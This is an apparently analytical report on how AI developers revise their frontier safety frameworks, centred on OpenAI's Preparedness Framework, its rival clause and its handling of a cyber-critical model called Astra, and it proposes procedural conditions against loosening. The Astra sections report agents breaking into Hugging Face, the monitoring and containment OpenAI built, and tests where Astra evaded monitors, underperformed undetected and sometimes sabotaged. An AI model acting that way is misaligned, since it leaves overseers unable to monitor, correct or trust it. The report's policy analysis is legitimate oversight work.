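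The beta's rule was longer and vaguer. OpenAI promised to reduce a Critical model's risk to High, and to have dependable evidence that the model would not start dangerous tasks on its own. It also promised monthly internal reports and forecasts, so that it could prepare safeguards in time. Version 2 has less about forecasting, though OpenAI still promised to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold.

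### OpenAI's clause on competitors

The escape clause in version 2 applies if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm this before it lowers its required safeguards in that area. It must also judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

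OpenAI mentioned only a rival that "releases" such a system in its announcement, but the clause in the framework also applies if a rival has developed one without releasing it. OpenAI described the clause in its change log as clarifying its focus on marginal risk, although the beta version of the framework had no such clause.

The limit on overall risk is the main constraint on how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. Suppose protection is scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI requires 8, and a careless rival releases a model protected at 3. Without the limit, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. Other developers with the same clause could do likewise, so the least careful company would set the floor for all of them. Whether the limit prevents this depends on OpenAI's own assessment of how much danger the rival's model has already created. If anyone can download that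 model, another weakly protected one may add little danger. If the rival has only a few customers, OpenAI's much larger audience could add a lot.

The critical blog post calls the clause an improvement that could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. The writer doesn't trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's, but prefers a public promise to do so over no promise. The writer also thinks the framework is too weak to constrain the company anyway.

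The clause's strength is that OpenAI's requirements stay in place until it confirms what a rival has done. Under Anthropic's current policy, uncertainty about rivals usually removes the duty to delay. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may also consider other companies' models, and any public evidence of their safeguards, whenever it judges whether OpenAI's own safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or acknowledging the influence.

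### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it can either find unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish given only a general goal.

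The second alternative dates from 2023. OpenAI loosened the wording of the first in 2025, which made the threshold easier to reach. Under the old wording, a model had to do this across all software, which hardly any test could establish. The 2025 revision probably made it easier for OpenAI to recognise Astra as dangerous.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
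| 18 August | described its stricter requirements and announced that the framework would change |
| 28 August | restarted its largest reinforcement learning run |
| 1 September | confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | released Astra, with limits on advanced cyber work |
| 28 September | proposed structured safety documentation for training runs |
| 18 November | described safety reviews at each stage of development |

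The framework called for a halt, but OpenAI paused only the activities that fell short of its new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. OpenAI could argue in its defence that it had determined only that Astra might be Critical, and that it specified stricter controls on the same day. But by 18 August it had only started to implement some of its new requirements, so it was working on a possibly Critical model while still building the protections such a model needed.

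### Which requirements applied during the rewrite?

Version 2 stayed in force, and OpenAI added requirements through a series of posts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set the strictest security for work involving Astra or other cyber models. Programs written by a model had to run in stronger isolation, and a single break-in was not supposed to give access to the internet. Many Astra workloads remained paused until they met the new standard.

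OpenAI also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, the monitoring covered every use with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

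The company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it after putting new requirements in place.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had built a chain of attacks that escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. In a separate test modelled on the July breach, Sol without its production safeguards targeted the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that it had met the framework's requirement to sufficiently minimise severe harm. It first gave a small group of testers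 access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, and planned to extend access to people who defend computer systems.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage without being caught. OpenAI stressed that these results came mainly from tests in which it had instructed the model to misbehave.

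OpenAI did anticipate this problem in Version 2. If a High or Critical model can undermine safeguards, the framework suggests that OpenAI show that its case for safety still holds. But this suggestion is in a table of "potential" responses, so it is not clear that OpenAI had to follow it.

### Has OpenAI published a new framework?

OpenAI does not appear to have done so. In August it said it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. Parts of the cyber thresholds do date from then, but OpenAI had replaced the release rule and much else in 2025.

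In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, which are full, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that standard aspirational.

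By 10 November, the newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page were a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, a cybersecurity model called GPT-6 Cyber, and protections for teenagers. OpenAI had therefore introduced GPT-6 Cyber before it had published the promised revision.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) is the fullest account of how the company now works. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system. It also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

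These practices are more demanding than version 2, particularly before release, but their status is weaker. Version 2 has a process for changes, a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, and a yearly review. OpenAI could skip all of these when dropping a practice it described only in a post. In the November post, OpenAI also writes that the group "may" review decisions about safeguards, whereas version 2 gives it the task of reviewing every release within the framework's scope. The difference may be loose drafting, but outsiders cannot tell whether the group's role has shrunk until a new text appears.

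OpenAI records changes to other documents more carefully. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, has a dated log of corrections. On 9 September, the company added that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable in other settings. A similar log for the August requirements would let readers follow the rewrite as it happens.

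### Learning from an incident, or rules written for an existing model?

One argument that OpenAI was learning from experience is that it corrected a specific mistake. Before July, it monitored the work it considered riskiest and left some training and testing with tools unmonitored. Constantin reports that it was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then extended monitoring to the kind of work it had missed. It accepted a large computing bill, delayed its biggest training run and later withheld a finished model. A company using revision to escape its commitments would hardly take on so much extra expense. OpenAI had also announced in 2025 that it would revise the framework for Critical models, so the revision was not a surprise. It denies that the measures are simply a reaction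 to the breach.

The other reading depends on the order of events. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached it first. By then the framework had lacked a standard for Critical models for almost sixteen months, and for the last six of them OpenAI had already been treating its models as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient 25 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. In that time the same company worked out what safeguards a Critical model required, built them and decided that Astra had passed, with no earlier standard to compare the result against.

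If OpenAI had written its standard in 2025, it might have set a minimum for how well monitors must be able to follow a Critical model. Astra could then have fallen short, and OpenAI would have had to delay it or openly lower the minimum. Instead, OpenAI reported the decline in monitorability and released the model. Three months later, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI proposed shared industry thresholds and suggested that the criteria for passing the first one should focus on whether developers can monitor their models.

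The expense is good evidence that OpenAI tightened its rules rather than loosening them in disguise. The complaint about order still stands, because a company can set itself a demanding standard and still stop at the level its next product can meet. Some of the mistake may also have been avoidable. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the July breach was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has tested that allegation yet, and the newspaper describes a case about how OpenAI built and tested its models rather than about changes to its framework.

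OpenAI said in August that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed, which Constantin took to mean help with the framework. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire have since gained access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. Their assignments cover model alignment, monitoring and the quality of OpenAI's tests. None of the assignments described in the article involves reviewing the framework's text or deciding whether a model has met it.

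Shared thresholds could eventually reduce OpenAI's need for its clause on competitors. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a common threshold, so that careful developers suffer no disadvantage. They would let the limits move as confidence in safety techniques grows, which is itself a revision clause. They leave open who would enforce the limits. They also favour measuring progress partly by how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that scores on this measure are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's, which come from its internal code.

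### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. Most of the additions made the framework more demanding. The second version recommended a level of security for each capability threshold and set out a fuller procedure for judging safeguards before release. The third extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. It also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework.

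In the second version of its framework, Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to confirm what a rival had done, announce that it was lowering its protections, or stay more careful than the rival. Google DeepMind was only warning that it might not follow its own framework, but the provision gives it more freedom than OpenAI's clause gives OpenAI.

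xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that covered only future models it was not yet developing, and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, released Grok 4 in July, and published the finished framework in August. A developer that misses a deadline for revising its framework breaks a commitment and keeps the weaker version in force without editing it.

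## Which procedures separate adaptation from loosening under pressure?

The wording of a revision does not show why a developer made it. But outsiders can check when the developer made the change, what evidence it gave and who could have refused. Seven conditions build on those checks:

1. The developer labels every change as a loosening or a tightening.
2. A loosening does not apply to a model already in training or testing.
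3. The developer publishes a redline before the change takes effect.
4. The reason for a loosening rests on new evidence about risk, and inability to comply does not count.
5. Someone independent can refuse a loosening, and not merely comment on it.
6. The developer shows that the loosening does not raise overall risk.
7. If a review is late, the old commitment stands.

No large developer's framework meets all seven. Several of them have older counterparts in water pollution law, drug trials and the US Constitution.

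### Labels and redlines

To label a change, a developer has to ask whether the new text requires it to do less in any situation. If so, the change is a loosening, even if it improves the framework in other ways. Under this test, the invented company Tarn could no longer present its split of one threshold into two as purely an improvement, because a model that helps 15 per cent of volunteers would need less protection than before.

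A developer can avoid labelling a change as a loosening by calling it a clarification, a word that both Anthropic and OpenAI have used for changes with real effects. An outsider could test the claim by applying the old and new texts to a few fixed cases, such as a model at 7, 15 or 30 per cent. If the texts require different safeguards, the change is more than a clarification. Labelling does not address reinterpretation, because a company can read the word "novice" differently without changing the text.

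A redline lets outsiders object only if it is published well before the change, thirty days before in Tarn's case. It is nearly useless when a company rewrites the whole framework, as Anthropic did in version 3.0. A table listing each old commitment beside its replacement would help more in that case, especially if it includes commitments the company has moved to a web page or a companion document.

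### Models already in training or testing

A company that may change its rules after seeing a bad result will sometimes get the result it wants by luck. Suppose Tarn's model truly helps 12 per cent of beginners, which is above the threshold of 10. In a trial with 100 volunteers, there is a 23 per cent chance that nine or fewer succeed and the model appears to be below the threshold. If Tarn may redesign and rerun the trial after a bad result, the chance of at least one reassuring result is 40 per cent in two trials and 54 per cent in three, even if Tarn has a decent reason for every redesign.

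Drug companies face the same temptation, which the US Food and Drug Administration addresses in *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019). If a company checks for success halfway through a trial and again at the end, using the usual standard each time, a useless drug has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing each check but a higher chance of passing at least one.

The FDA accepts changes to a trial, but it wants the company to plan them before anyone compares the treatment groups, including the number and timing of the checks and the exact rule for acting on them. In a trial of a drug for severe head injury, the planners did not know how patients on placebo would fare. They arranged in advance to look at results for all patients together, which would not show whether the drug was working better than placebo. After that check, they raised the number of patients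 from 400 to 450.

These rules depend heavily on what information prompts a change. The FDA will often accept a well-motivated change that relies only on information from outside the trial. It strongly discourages unplanned changes prompted by the trial's own comparative results unless the company has met the agency first. A company may check the results sooner or later than planned because recruitment is slow, but not because the latest result is close to a decision threshold. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could lengthen its testing interval because its testers are overstretched, but not because its newest model is near a threshold. It could also justify a loosening more convincingly with a study of an older model than with the scores of the model that would be held to the looser rule.

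The comparison with drug trials weakens because a drug company can leave the interim results to an independent committee. The FDA warns that without this separation, it is very hard to show that outside information alone prompted a change to the trial. An outside tester could run an AI developer's threshold tests and report only the final answer, but the engineers work with the model every day and would still have a good idea of what it can do. A framework also has to cope with dangers that nobody listed, whereas a trial tests a question that the company chose. The FDA's guidance isn't binding, but a company that ignores it risks its drug's approval, and AI developers need no comparable approval.

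Delaying when a decision takes effect is another way to keep self-interest out of it. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a law that changes the pay of members of Congress cannot take effect "until an election of Representatives shall have intervened". *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) explains that voters' anger over a pay rise isn't enough on its own, because members who expect to lose their seats have the most reason to vote themselves an immediate rise. Under the amendment, these members have the least reason to vote for a rise, since the money may go to the rivals who replace them.

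A delay that starts with each decision works better than a fixed date, because the decision-makers know less about whom the change will affect. The Constitution barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808, and Congress passed its ban in 1807, knowing exactly who would gain and lose. Similarly, if Tarn could change its framework only each January, it would know which models the January text would cover. It would be less sure if a loosening applied only to models whose training starts after the change. Tarn might be able to forecast its next model fairly well but the one after that only vaguely, so the delay should ideally cover both.

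Like a member of Congress with a safe seat, a developer can expect to still be in charge when the change takes effect. Only its uncertainty about future models restrains it, and that uncertainty may be small. Vermeule also warns that such rules reduce decision-makers' information and energy. A developer might have to keep a rule for a generation of models after learning that it is wrong, or might not bother to correct it.

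Tarn could still evade the delay by renaming its model or by starting a "new" training run from old weights. The condition should therefore cover any model built on weights that existed when the company announced the change. The delay gives less protection against a company that drops a promise before any model comes under it. Legal Planet's *Legal Safeguards Against Deregulation* describes the same gap in American environmental law, where the rules easiest to remove are recent ones that have not yet taken effect. Anthropic's promise to pause was at a similar stage when the company dropped it.

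### New evidence about risk

The closest legal precedent for limiting the reasons a company may give for a revision is the rule against weaker permits in section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act (U.S. Code, *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, 2018). Factories and sewage works need a permit to discharge pollutants into American rivers. Each permit limits how much they may release and lasts up to five years. Under the rule, which Congress passed in 1987, a new permit generally cannot contain a weaker limit than the old one.

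Elder's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) memorandum, *Interim Guidance on Implementation of Section 402(o) Anti-backsliding Rules*, describes two situations that the rule governs. In the first, an official sets a factory's permit limit by professional judgement, and the EPA later publishes a less strict national guideline. The factory may not use the new guideline to justify weakening its permit. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to keep its own strict threshold when the industry settled on a looser one. The second situation concerns limits based on water quality, which officials may relax only under a separate set of tests.

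Congress also listed exceptions.

| A weaker limit is possible if | Nearest equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| the plant has changed substantially since the permit, in a way that justifies it | a new model or a new security system |
| new information would have justified it from the start, or the permit contained a technical or legal mistake | a trial that shows a danger to be smaller than feared |
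| events outside the company's control make it necessary, and no reasonable remedy exists | a rival's reckless release |
| the company has obtained one of several modifications that the Act provides for | a waiver that the framework provides for |
| the company installed the required equipment, ran it properly and still missed the limit | a developer that built the required security and still fell short |

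The exception for new information contains the most useful test for AI frameworks. The new information must be something that would have justified the weaker limit when officials issued the permit, so a company can't rely on a study that only shows how expensive the limit has become.

Congress also excluded revised test methods from what counts as new information. The same exclusion would be too strict for AI, where poor tests do produce wrong thresholds. A milder version would let a better test support a looser rule only if the developer ran the old and new tests on the same model and published both results. Developers could still commission only studies whose results they expected to like, so the evidence needs a reviewer who is free to reject it.

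The last exception shows that the Clean Water Act sometimes accepts inability to comply as an excuse. A company that qualifies may get a limit that reflects what its equipment actually achieved. The condition proposed for AI is harsher because a developer can hold back a model, while a town cannot switch off its sewage works until it finds a better filter. Still, a developer that has made every reasonable effort and narrowly missed has a legitimate grievance. The honest course is to delay the model or admit the breach, and to rewrite the rule only if the evidence shows that it was wrong.

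Pollution permits differ from safety frameworks in other ways. Inspectors can compare two limits on the same pollutant, but two descriptions of good security may have no common unit. In AI, the exception for a changed plant would apply so often that the rule would have little effect, because developers replace their main product every few months. A factory also has to persuade a government official to weaken its permit, while Tarn decides for itself whether to weaken its framework.

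### Outside refusal and overall risk

Under the Clean Water Act, where a state issues permits, the EPA has ninety days to object to a proposed permit, and the state cannot issue it over that objection. The EPA must give its reasons and the limits it would have set. The requirement to state those limits would be worth copying in AI safety frameworks, because a reviewer who has to describe an acceptable change cannot simply block everything. States must also notify the public of each application and offer a chance for a hearing before they decide.

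Anthropic's board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it changes the policy. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the same rule from version 2.0, so the Trust's role in changing the policy has not grown since October 2024. The Trust can already veto some Risk Reports, and Anthropic could add one sentence to the policy that extends this veto to changes that loosen it.

A reviewer's power to refuse a revision stops a company's managers from exempting themselves from the framework. The company could weaken that power by appointing a friendly reviewer, withholding documents or replacing someone who refuses too often. Reviewers therefore need a fixed term, access to the test results and the right to disclose publicly that they refused.

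The risk condition catches a well-justified loosening that still increases risk. A company can evade it by loosening its framework in small steps. Suppose Tarn revises its framework eight times and each revision raises the risk by 5 per cent, which Tarn calls negligible. Total risk has then risen by almost half. Tarn should measure each change against the original framework as well as the previous version.

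Procedures also differ in how they treat risk created by others. Under the Clean Water Act, officials can never weaken a pollution limit if doing so would violate the river's water quality standard, so a factory on an already dirty river has less room to pollute. Escape clauses in AI safety frameworks do the opposite, giving a developer more room when a rival is reckless.

Which approach suits AI depends on whether the dangers from different developers add up. Two companies with poorly guarded weights give thieves two chances, much like two polluters on one river. But if anyone can already download a dangerous model, a second one with slightly weaker filters may add little danger. A developer that relies on this argument should have to show that its model adds nothing important, such as greater ability or a much larger audience.

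### Late reviews

Some promises last only until the next review, or depend on a standard the company has not yet written. Without a default, a company could weaken them by doing nothing. Under the seventh condition, if Tarn's annual review were four months late, its 10 per cent threshold would still apply to the new model.

The equivalent in drug trials is a binding futility rule, which requires a company to stop a trial that is unlikely to succeed. If the company continues anyway, the FDA will probably treat the trial as having failed to show that the drug works, even if the final result is good, so the company has little to gain by ignoring the rule.

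This condition does little if the old commitment restricts nothing. xAI's draft framework covered only future models, so keeping it in force during a late review restrained nobody. OpenAI had a stricter default, which was to halt work on Critical models until it had written the safeguards, but it treated Astra as only possibly Critical and continued some work. A default works best if it specifies which work stops and applies even when a model's status is uncertain.

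### Anthropic's version 2.2 and OpenAI's clause on competitors

In May 2025, eight days before first applying its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic expanded the group of insiders the standard does not have to protect against. A clause OpenAI added to its framework a month earlier allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

| Condition | Anthropic's version 2.2 | OpenAI's clause |
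|---|---|---|
| Label | partly met: Anthropic named the excluded insiders but called the revision minor | not met: OpenAI's log called the new clause a clarification |
| No loosening for current models | not met | not met, since OpenAI can use it for a finished model |
| Redline with thirty days' notice | not met | not met: OpenAI must acknowledge an adjustment but need not announce it in advance |
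| New evidence about risk | doubtful: Anthropic gave a new argument and no new finding | partly met: a rival's release is a new fact |
| Independent refusal | not met: the board only had to consult the Trust | not met: OpenAI's leadership decides |
| No rise in overall risk | Anthropic argued that insiders added little | required, but OpenAI is the judge |
| Old commitment stands | not relevant | met: requirements stay until OpenAI confirms what the rival did |

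The ban on loosening for current models would have had the largest effect in Anthropic's case. The company would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 against the insiders in question, hold the model back, or release it and admit the gap. A thirty-day notice requirement would have had a similar effect, because a change announced on 14 May would not have applied until about three weeks after the launch.

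Neither condition requires proof of bad faith. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had been preparing the stricter standard before any model required it, so it had time to propose the change earlier. Anthropic may have been right that these insiders added little risk, in which case the ban would have delayed a harmless correction until the next model. That delay seems acceptable in exchange for removing the suspicion.

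The same ban would abolish OpenAI's clause, which exists so that OpenAI can respond quickly to a rival. The condition that matters for this clause is independent refusal. OpenAI's tests, including the one on overall risk, are sensible, but OpenAI applies all of them itself while a rival is taking its customers. Labelling would have shown readers in April 2025 that OpenAI had created a new way to lower its safeguards.

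### OpenAI's proposal for limits that move

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose industry limits that would change with human capabilities and with confidence in safety techniques. Their proposal builds on an essay that Pachocki published on 22 November, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

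Confidence alone wouldn't meet the condition on new evidence, because the people who want to proceed may also be the confident ones. For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests measuring how well developers can monitor their models. But it reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, which is currently a reason not to raise the limit. Altman's post, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, mentions only limits that "can increase over time", but a rule for adaptation should also specify what lowers them.

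Tying the limits to human capabilities creates another problem, because the limits can then rise with the technology they are supposed to restrain. If the limit is twice what people can do, and people working with AI tools become 50 per cent more capable, the limit also rises by 50 per cent. That permits better tools, which raise human capability again. A fixed baseline, like the 2021 one in OpenAI's weapons thresholds, avoids this.

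OpenAI's preferred measure of progress, a text-prediction score called perplexity, also misses some gains in capability. Infocom reports that Pachocki admitted it does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much more capable at the same perplexity, which would loosen the limit without any edit for a redline to show.

Shared limits would still address the competitive pressure behind many decisions to loosen. OpenAI writes that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. If every developer faces the same limit, none gains by loosening alone. But they could all gain by loosening together, so the body that changes the limits should include people who aren't developers.

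### Emergencies, secrets and mixed changes

Most emergencies call for tighter rules, which none of these conditions delays. A slow procedure could do harm, however, when a safeguard is itself the cause of the emergency. Tarn's filters might block hospital researchers during an outbreak, or its monitoring software might turn out to leak the weights it was supposed to protect. Tarn should be able to suspend such a safeguard at once for a stated number of days, if it tells the independent reviewer and the suspension expires automatically. A second suspension of the same safeguard should go through the full procedure, or Tarn could keep renewing the suspension by declaring new emergencies. A competitor's launch should not count as an emergency, because OpenAI and others can plan for that in advance.

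Security is a better reason for keeping details private. If Tarn published a redline showing that it no longer guards against a certain kind of theft, thieves could use that information. Tarn could instead publish the label, the subject and the reviewer's decision, and give the full text only to the reviewer. Drug trials divide information in this way. The committee that sees the interim results generally sends the company its recommendations without the figures behind them. The public would then have to trust Tarn's reviewer, which is a loss, but a smaller one than having to trust Tarn.

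Mixed changes, which tighten some rules and loosen others, are the most common difficulty in labeling revisions. The Clean Water Act compares each limit with its predecessor, so a factory cannot offset a weaker limit on lead with a stricter one on zinc. A developer could likewise split a mixed change into its parts and send only the looser ones through the procedure. This would block some worthwhile trades, such as replacing a clumsy control with a better one of a different kind, so the reviewer could judge those packages as a whole. If the developer and reviewer can't agree on the direction of a change, it should count as a loosening, because the developer can always keep the old rule in the meantime.

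### The ratchet effect

The most serious objection to a strict procedure is that it might make the first version of a framework weaker. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed a related problem in planned economies. Planners used a factory's current output to set its later targets, so a manager had to weigh the reward for a good year against harder targets to come. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes how Soviet factories that met their plan got higher targets in later years, which gave managers a reason to hold back.

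If an AI developer can never lower a standard, it has a reason to start with a low one. Holders of pollution permits have a similar incentive, and *Antibacksliding*, a legal article on the Clean Water Act, warns them to examine limits carefully before agreeing to them. The comparison is loose because AI developers set their own targets.

Suppose Tarn is considering a safeguard that costs 10 for each of its next five models, and that publicly promising to use it is worth 45 in reputation and goodwill. There is a 0.7 probability that the safeguard is necessary, and Tarn will learn whether it is after the first model. A review would cost 2.

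| Rule on loosening | Expected cost of keeping to the rule | What Tarn does |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn can never loosen | 50 | makes no promise |
| Tarn can loosen with evidence and outside approval | 40 | promises, and keeps the safeguard if it is necessary |
| Tarn can loosen whenever it likes | as little as 0 | promises, and may drop the safeguard at once |

The 40 consists of 10 for the first model, 0.7 × 40 for the other four, and the review. In this example, a total ban on revision loses a useful promise, and free revision makes the promise almost worthless. But the ban does damage only if the promise is worth between 40 and 50 to Tarn. Below 40, Tarn wouldn't make the promise under either strict rule, and above 50 it would make the promise even under the ban. Nobody knows how many real commitments fall into that range.

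The conditions here resemble the middle row, since they allow a loosening that has evidence behind it. They still make loosening harder and less certain, so some ratchet effect would remain. That effect may already exist without a formal ban, because companies expect anger when they weaken a promise. OpenAI put its August security requirements in posts, and Anthropic has kept its 14-day wait out of its policy. Both would make sense for companies that don't want to be stuck with a standard, although slow drafting would also explain them.

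Competition can weaken the ratchet effect in some settings. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran an experiment in which workers who produced more could expect tougher terms later. Workers held back substantially, but hardly at all once the researchers introduced labour market competition. The equivalent for AI would be customers, insurers or governments that reward the developer with the strongest framework. So far, developers have mostly competed on capability, which discourages strong frameworks.

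A minimum standard set by an outside party is a more dependable remedy. The Clean Water Act can have a strict rule against weakening permits because national guidelines and water quality standards also limit how weak the first permit can be. The EU Code similarly requires frameworks to be at least state of the art. Without such a minimum, a ban on loosening would hold the most careful developers to their promises while rewarding those that promised least.

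## How should a rubric score a revision clause?

Outside graders mostly score the safeguards that a framework promises and pay much less attention to how easily the developer could withdraw those promises. The best-known rubrics score this only in passing.

### The 2024 grading rubric

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* addresses revision most directly. Alaga and colleagues give graders seven criteria. Credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company will follow it, and transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can check. Of the 21 indicators that specify these criteria, four fall under robustness: safety margins, redundancies, stress testing and revisions.

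The grader asks, "Is the framework continually reviewed and updated where appropriate?" A company scores best if it reviews the framework regularly, learns from new research and its own mistakes, and states in advance when the framework will need an update. Under "external scrutiny," the rubric also calls for independent experts to review each update.

Grades run from A to F. An A means that the framework fully satisfies a criterion, with only marginal improvements possible and effort that clearly matches the stakes. A C means that it covers the core of the criterion but leaves notable gaps, and an F means that almost every part needs work. To save time, graders would normally grade the seven criteria rather than the 21 indicators, so revision would not usually get a grade of its own. If the four indicators under its criterion counted equally, revision would determine a quarter of one of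 the seven grades.

Suppose a fictional company, Tarn, raises its threshold from 10 to 15 per cent of volunteers, posts the new text with a changelog and promises another review in a year. Tarn would score well on the revision indicator because it has just reviewed and updated its framework. A grader could object only that the update wasn't "appropriate", and the rubric has no test for that. The direction and timing of the change don't affect the grade.

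Tarn's feasibility grade might even rise, since that criterion covers how hard the commitments are to meet and Tarn has made one of them easier. The change should lower its grade for credibility or safety margins, but only if the grader thinks 15 per cent is too high. A grader who reads only the new text has no reason to suspect that the figure used to be lower.

The indicator made more sense in 2024, when only four companies had published frameworks and Alaga and colleagues expected most first versions to be inadequate. A company that wrote a framework and then forgot about it was probably the bigger worry.

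### SaferAI's ratings

Stelling and colleagues, whose ratings come from the nonprofit SaferAI, score the current text of each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria. Overall scores range from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a scoring sheet from July of that year, lists SaferAI's twenty governance criteria, none of which covers how a company may change its framework.

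Revision clauses still earn some marks indirectly. Microsoft gets 90 per cent for describing its governance publicly, partly because it commits to a review every six months. Anthropic gets 75 per cent for oversight from outside the board, partly because it consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust on policy changes, although the Trust cannot refuse them.

A company that loosens its framework can also lose marks on other criteria. xAI was one of two companies that revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were assessing them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give such testers unredacted versions of its publications. Its mark for involving external auditors fell from 50 per cent in July to 10 per cent in the later assessment.

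Google DeepMind scored 90 per cent in July for having a committee that advises managers on risk. It lost marks on that criterion after replacing the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also lost marks for removing a number from its AI research threshold, which had referred to roughly twice the pace of 2020 to 2024 and now refers to "historical rates". It lost further marks for a new provision that lets it justify a release by how little risk the release adds compared with competitors.

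These losses barely show in the total score. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent overall in July 2025, before the revision, and 20 per cent again afterwards, presumably because the revision also added protections that offset the losses.

It is harder to tell from the ratings whether SaferAI marked Anthropic down for version 2.0 of its policy. When that version appeared in October 2024, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argued that it was vaguer than the first, because Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with general descriptions. SaferAI's score for Anthropic in July 2025 was 35 per cent, lower than in its first round in October 2024. But Anthropic revised the policy twice more between the rounds, and SaferAI also changed what it assessed. The first round covered system cards and published research, which Stelling and colleagues left out of the later one.

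The change of scope matters for other companies too. Semafor described the second round as the same analysis and reported that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta in the first round. Some of that reversal may be due to the narrower evidence, because Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's lead to the explicit commitments in its framework.

### The AI Safety Index

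For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. One area is safety frameworks, which has four indicators taken from SaferAI: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance. Revision is not one of them. The table shows the safety framework grades from the July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index.

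| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D |

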